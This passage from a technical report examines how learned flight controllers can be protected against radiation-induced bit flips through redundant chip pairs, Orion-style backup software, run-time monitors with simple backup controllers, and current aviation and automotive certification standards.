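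The aviation limit allows very few such mistakes. If engineers protected a quarter of the large controller's weights, 42 billion bits would remain unprotected and flip about 21 times an hour. To meet the limit, at most two of those bits could be catastrophic, and no practical number of tests could show that. Leaving them unprotected would save about 0.66 gigabytes out of 7.9. For the small controller, protecting every weight adds so little overhead that there is no reason to protect only some.

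It is better to base the choice of which weights or bits to protect on a proof. For example, BFAVerifier narrowed the single-parameter faults that might be dangerous in a collision-avoidance network to about 13 parameters for one requirement. A proof about the lowest bits could likewise justify leaving them unprotected. Where only tests are available, selective repair could still be useful in addition to a checksum over all the weights, because the checksum would trigger a reload if a bit flipped in a weight that the tests had wrongly dismissed.

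## Backup channels, run-time monitors and certification rules

A vehicle can stay safe while one of its computers calculates wrong commands, as long as something blocks those commands and something else takes over the steering. The Orion spacecraft, which carried four astronauts on the Artemis II mission to the Moon in 2026, works this way. Orion's software is conventional, so its design also shows what would have to change for a learned controller.

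### Orion's computers

Orion has four flight control modules with two processors each, so eight processors run the same software at once. *Avionics System Architecture for NASA Orion Vehicle* (Baggerman, 2010) described the idea at the design stage. The two processors in each module work independently, and the computer compares their outputs bit by bit and blocks any command on which they differ.

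According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, when a mismatch occurs in the finished spacecraft, the module stops all its outputs, resets itself, gets the spacecraft's position from the other modules, and rejoins them within 22 seconds. HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail* reports that the memory stores three copies of the data and takes a majority vote each time a processor reads a byte.

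A pair of processors can detect an error but can't tell which of the two is wrong, so another module has to take over. Tsai (2026), in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer*, quotes an article by Logan Kugler explaining that the spacecraft uses the first module on a priority list and moves to the next if that one has gone silent.

The rocket that launches Orion uses voting instead, according to Hodson's *There's A Traitor Among Us*. Voting needs only three computers to get through one fault without interruption. But a faulty computer may send different values to different receivers, which is called a Byzantine fault, and the voters then have to agree on what it sent. Self-checking pairs need more processors, but the selector doesn't have to compare answers.

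If each Orion module went silent once an hour, a very pessimistic assumption, it would be out of action for 22 of every 3,600 seconds, or 0.6% of the time. If the failures were independent, all four modules would be silent together about a billionth of the time (0.006⁴).

However, the modules aren't fully independent. NASA's *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* points out that they run identical software on identical hardware, so a single problem could stop all of them. The backup therefore has different hardware, a different operating system and compiler, and code written by different developers. According to slides with the same title by Hirsh and Gupta (2023), the backup has fewer than 40,000 lines of handwritten code, while the primary software has more than 750,000 lines.

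The backup does less than the primary software and leaves more decisions to people. It provides the core functions for about three hours while the crew and ground staff restore the primary software. During launch, engine burns and re-entry, a restart would take too long, so the backup runs continuously and sends commands that the spacecraft ignores unless the primary computers stop sending theirs. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the backup ran during re-entry but never took control.

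### What identical copies of a network can't catch

Engineers could run a learned controller on pairs of chips in the same way. If a particle flips a bit in one chip's copy of the weights, the two chips' commands differ as soon as the flip affects the output, and the pair stops sending commands. The computer can then reload the weights from a trusted copy.

If two redundant computers load the same corrupted weights file, they will produce the same wrong command, so comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Check bits calculated at the end of training would reveal the corruption, but not a flaw produced by training, which both copies would also have. The A320 recall showed that a whole fleet can share a weakness in this way.

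Failures that affect several supposedly separate channels are called common-cause failures, and even a few of them can cancel most of the benefit of extra copies. Take the Coral chip from the neutron-beam tests, with about 0.00009 silent errors an hour at 40,000 feet near the pole. A pair of these chips would go silent about 0.00018 times an hour. If a second pair stands by and a silent pair takes 22 seconds to recover, the rate at which both are silent together through independent faults is

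2 × 0.00018² × (22/3,600) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

If one in a hundred silences comes from something that stops both pairs, such as a power fault, both pairs stop together 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, about 4,500 times as often. A third or fourth pair would hardly reduce this rate if the same power fault stopped it too.

A solar storm is a less obvious common cause because it raises the upset rate of every chip at once. At the peak of the 1956 storm, the rate was about 1,000 times the quiet level, so independent double silences would have been a million times as frequent, or one every 2,500 hours. The average frequency of double silences over quiet and stormy periods therefore depends on the average of the squared upset rate, which is much larger than the square of the average rate.

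A second network trained on the same data would be a poor equivalent of Orion's backup, even if it had a different structure. Its arithmetic would be different, so the same hardware defect would probably affect it differently. But both networks could easily make the same mistake in situations the data didn't cover. A small conventional controller is more independent and much easier to check.

### Comparison needs repeatable arithmetic

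Bit-by-bit comparison works only if two fault-free processors always produce identical results. In floating-point arithmetic, the result can depend on the order of the additions. With 32-bit numbers,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

because the nearest numbers that the format can represent around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing.

A processor that performs operations one at a time can keep their order fixed. Orion's flight computers can do this because they use single-core processors of a design introduced in 2002. A large network needs parallel hardware because one such processor, even at a billion multiplications a second, would take seven seconds for one pass through 7 billion weights. A graphics processor divides each sum among many threads, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the program, the chip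 and the number of inputs it processes together.

Geissler and colleagues saw a related effect in their fault-injection tests. The frequency of infinities and NaNs varied slightly depending on whether the network ran on an ordinary processor or a graphics processor, and on how many images the graphics processor handled at a time. They attributed this to graphics-processor optimisations that don't strictly follow the floating-point standard. The differences appeared in damaged networks, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary outputs, but they are still a good reason to test repeatability before relying on a comparison.

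Integer arithmetic avoids this problem, as it does for row and column sums. The remaining steps, such as applying the scale factors, are few enough to run in a fixed order. Engineers can force a fixed order throughout a floating-point network, but this usually slows it down somewhat.

They could also accept small differences, but then small faults would go undetected. Suppose the comparison allows two pitch corrections to differ by 0.1 degrees. A weight fault that adds just under 0.1 degrees to one correction at every step would go unnoticed, even though a steady offset of about that size caused the half-degree pitch error in the earlier example.

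A tolerance doesn't work for networks that choose among options, like the planner in the Minecraft tests. If two options have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order and make two fault-free copies issue different instructions.

The copies also need identical inputs. If one reads the pitch rate a few milliseconds later than the other, their commands differ even when neither has a fault. Orion's data network delivers critical messages at fixed times, which makes identical inputs much easier to guarantee.

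### A monitor with a simple backup

A run-time monitor checks the vehicle's state instead of comparing two copies. It hands control to a simple backup controller before the vehicle reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. This arrangement, often called a simplex architecture, covers bad commands from any cause, including a corrupted file or a mistake that the network learned in training.

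Engineers first define the safe set, meaning all the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits. The backup can be a conventional controller with a handful of constants, so engineers can work out this set by established methods. The switching rule must leave enough time for the backup to take effect, so at every check the monitor assumes that the network will give the worst possible command until then. If the vehicle would leave the safe set under that assumption, the monitor switches to the backup immediately.

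Suppose an airliner flying at low speed must not pitch up beyond 15 degrees. A damaged network can accelerate the nose upwards by at most *a* = 5 degrees per second squared, and the backup can slow its rotation by *b* = 4 degrees per second squared. The delay *τ* is 0.3 seconds, made up of 0.1 until the next check, 0.1 to switch and 0.1 for the elevator to move. If the pitch angle is *θ* and the pitch rate is *q*, then

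highest pitch = *θ* + *qτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*q* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*)

The second and third terms are the rise during the delay, and the last is the rise while the backup stops the rotation. The monitor has to switch when the result reaches 15.

| Pitch rate | Rise during the delay | Rise while the backup acts | Monitor switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees per second | 0.2 degrees | 0.3 degrees | 14.5 degrees |
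| 3 degrees per second | 1.1 degrees | 2.5 degrees | 11.3 degrees |
| 6 degrees per second | 2.0 degrees | 7.0 degrees | 5.9 degrees |

A fixed threshold of, say, 14 degrees would therefore be safe for a slow drift and far too late for a fast one.

If the delay were one second instead of 0.3, an aircraft pitching up at 3 degrees per second would have to switch to the backup at 1.5 degrees, and the monitor would interrupt many ordinary manoeuvres. A backup that had to start up first would be too slow to be useful, so the backup should run continuously, as Orion's does in critical phases.

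A pitch limit alone wouldn't have protected the passengers on JetBlue flight 1230 either. At a cruising speed of 230 metres per second, people become weightless if the flight path bends downwards at about 2.4 degrees per second, long before the nose reaches a dangerous angle. The monitor would also need a limit on vertical acceleration.

"Run-time monitoring" can also mean checking that a network's inputs resemble the data it was designed for, as in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). This kind of check can't detect a flipped weight, because the inputs are normal.

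### What the monitor leaves open

The calculation assumes that the monitor is working. If it runs on the same chip as the network, one functional interrupt can stop both. The monitor therefore needs its own processor, memory and power supply, and preferably its own sensors. A monitor that receives bad data can also cause an accident, as the stall protection did on Qantas flight 72.

Wrong but plausible commands remain a problem. An aircraft that climbs half a degree too steeply stays well inside a 15-degree limit. A second monitor that allowed the altitude to stray by 60 metres would catch this fault in cruise after about 30 seconds, but 60 metres is too much just before landing. Engineers need tighter limits near the ground, but these cause more unnecessary switches to the backup.

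The backup must also be available when it is needed. With two pairs of Coral chips, hardware faults would trigger it about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. To keep catastrophes below one in a billion hours, the backup can be unavailable at most once in every 1,800 times it is needed. If it fails without warning once in 100,000 hours, mechanics would have to test it about every 110 hours. With one pair of chips instead of two, the backup would be needed 100 times as often, and mechanics would have to test it about every hour.

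Hardware faults may not be the main reason for switching to the backup, though. If, with working hardware, the network still makes one bad decision every 100 hours that only the backup can correct, the backup can be unavailable at most once in every 10 million times it is needed. To meet that limit, it would have to check itself about every 70 seconds. A developer relying on a monitor therefore needs a network that seldom triggers it, even when the hardware is perfect.

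Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the network. Reloading the weights clears a bit flip but doesn't fix a marginal core, so returning control to a chip with such a core could start a cycle of failures and recoveries. It seems safer to allow one return after the reloaded weights pass their check, and to stay on the backup for the rest of the flight if the fault recurs.

### What the certification texts cover

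Some certification texts are binding, and others describe a method that regulators accept or recommend. The binding rules on system safety apply to all equipment on an airliner, so they cover learned controllers without mentioning them. For example, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies to a fault in a neural network weight as well as to a fault in a valve.

EASA's memorandum on single-event effects is explicitly non-binding. EASA says it covers small and large aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. It concerns equipment, so running a neural network does not put a computer outside its scope.

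Two older development standards, DO-178C for airborne software and DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware, mainly aim to prevent and find design mistakes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both will remain unchanged and that a new standard for machine learning will supplement them. They also note that engineers learn little about a network from the share of code that tests exercise, a common measure of software testing. One test case can exercise every neuron, but it can't show what damage to each weight would do.

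The new standard is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gives June 2026 as the target date for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

According to the presentation, graphics processors, memory and other supporting hardware "are treated as random hardware". Presumably, the existing hardware safety analysis would then cover weight faults, as it should. But the same slide describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", and a correct model with a bit flipped in flight fits neither description. Hardware engineers can supply the rate of such flips, but someone with access to the network has to determine their effects, and the two statements don't make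 clear who that is.

The draft also excludes the most critical items. Aviation standards grade items from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. The first edition covers nothing above level C, and EASA will initially accept no learned components with items at level A or B. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a part a lower level if an independent part protects against its failures. A learned pitch controller might therefore qualify at level C alongside a level A monitor and backup. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a network is part of a larger system, which leaves open whether an independent monitor would justify one.

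Many learned controllers face another obstacle because the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The controllers of the walking robots and the InnoCube satellite were trained by reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE does not expect to finish studying this gap until June 2027. A developer could train a second network to copy the commands of a reinforcement-trained one. This would technically be supervised learning, but regulators may not accept it.

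EASA's rulemaking is further along. In November 2025, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI systems that assist or work with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, and a second proposal will apply the rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a draft of its latest guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

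EASA's central concept is learning assurance, which it defines as actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". A particle strike after training isn't such an error, so an applicant could complete learning assurance without addressing weight faults. EASA does require applicants to assess any later change to the hardware that runs the network. Such a change also affects radiation evidence, because beam results for one chip don't carry over to another.

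The FAA is working case by case. Its first agreed method covers a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, at level D. The FAA has also listed six properties that applicants should measure, including the expected error and how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, but none concerns changes in the weights.

In the UK, a special condition can fill a gap in the general rules for one type of aircraft or project, and it is binding where it applies. In *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, the UK CAA judges the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for learned systems, partly because the models are complex and opaque.

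An appendix to the CoDANN report, which EASA released in January 2024, compared graphics processors with EASA's guidance on complex hardware and multi-core processors and identified several challenges. For a large learned controller that runs on a graphics processor, the chip may therefore complicate certification even before anyone assesses the controller's weights.

Road vehicles have a more direct rule on hardware. ISO 26262, a voluntary standard that carmakers widely follow, limits dangerous random hardware failures regardless of what the hardware computes. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers random hardware errors in AI components. For European space projects, ECSS (2024) has published a machine learning handbook that classifies failure modes and gives an example FMEA table. The handbook is only guidance, but a customer can make an ECSS standard binding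 by writing it into the contract.

| Text | Force | Hardware faults in a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner system-safety rules | Requirement | Covered, like all other failures |
| EASA memorandum on single-event effects | Guidance | Covered through the equipment |
| DO-178C and DO-254 | Accepted methods | Mainly address design mistakes |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Left to the existing hardware analysis |
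| EASA's learning assurance | Guidance, rules proposed | Outside the definition |
| FAA's six properties | Expectations for applicants | Silent on changed weights |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary standard | Covered by limits on hardware failures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Included in its scope |
| ECSS handbook | Guidance | Offers failure modes and an FMEA example |

### An assurance argument for one controller

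Suppose an applicant wants to fly the small pitch controller with 8-bit weights on two pairs of chips, with a separate monitor and a conventional backup. The main claim is that hardware faults in the controller cause a loss of pitch control less than once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the limit for catastrophic failures, and that no single fault can cause such a loss. The applicant would need to support at least the following claims.

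| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The computers start with the approved weights | Check bits calculated after training, and a test in which the computers reject a damaged file |
| Faults are no more frequent than assumed | Flux model, beam tests of the actual chips, and a procedure for solar storms |
| Memory repairs or reports flipped weights | Proof of what the code can correct, measured share of multiple-bit upsets, and flips injected into the real memory |
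| Fault-free chips give identical commands | Analysis of the order of arithmetic, and bit-by-bit comparison on many inputs |
| A faulty chip disagrees with its partner | Beam test of one chip in a working pair, and analysis of common causes |
| The monitor switches in time | Proof of the switching rule, measured delays, and flight data on how fast the aircraft can pitch |
| Faults inside the monitor's limits do no serious harm | Closed-loop tests with every bit flipped in turn, and proofs for single damaged parameters |
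| The backup is ready and independent | Self-tests, analysis of common causes, and service records |
| The assumptions stay true | Counts of corrected flips, silences and switches in service |

Geissler and colleagues made a similar, smaller argument for image classifiers. They assumed that when a fault produced an infinity or a NaN, the system could repeat the calculation or use a fallback such as an emergency stop. Under that assumption, such faults affect availability rather than safety. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the applicant has to justify the assumption.

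If the system is allowed only a tenth of the catastrophic limit, the backup has to be tested every 11 hours instead of every 110. The result depends just as strongly on the assumption that one silence in a hundred has a shared cause, and that fraction is much harder to measure. Beam tests can't reveal a shared power fault, and even a large fleet would have very few such events. Engineers would have to justify the figure mostly by examining the design for anything the two pairs have in common.

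Retraining the network would invalidate only part of this evidence. The upset rates, the memory code, the switching rule and the backup don't depend on the values of the weights, so the evidence for them remains valid unless the hardware or the aircraft changes. Engineers would have to recompute the check bits and repeat the comparison tests and the study of faults within the monitor's limits. With 8-bit weights, repeating the earlier bit-by-bit test of the small controller would take less than a day on a thousand processor cores. For a network with billions of weights, neither this test nor the proofs are feasible, so the monitor would have to limit the harm from almost every fault.

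The backup also needs attention after each change. One lesson Hirsh and Gupta list from Orion is that people can forget the backup when they fix or change the primary software. For example, if a retrained network flies closer to the pitch limit, the old switching rule is still safe, but the backup will take over more often than the argument assumed.
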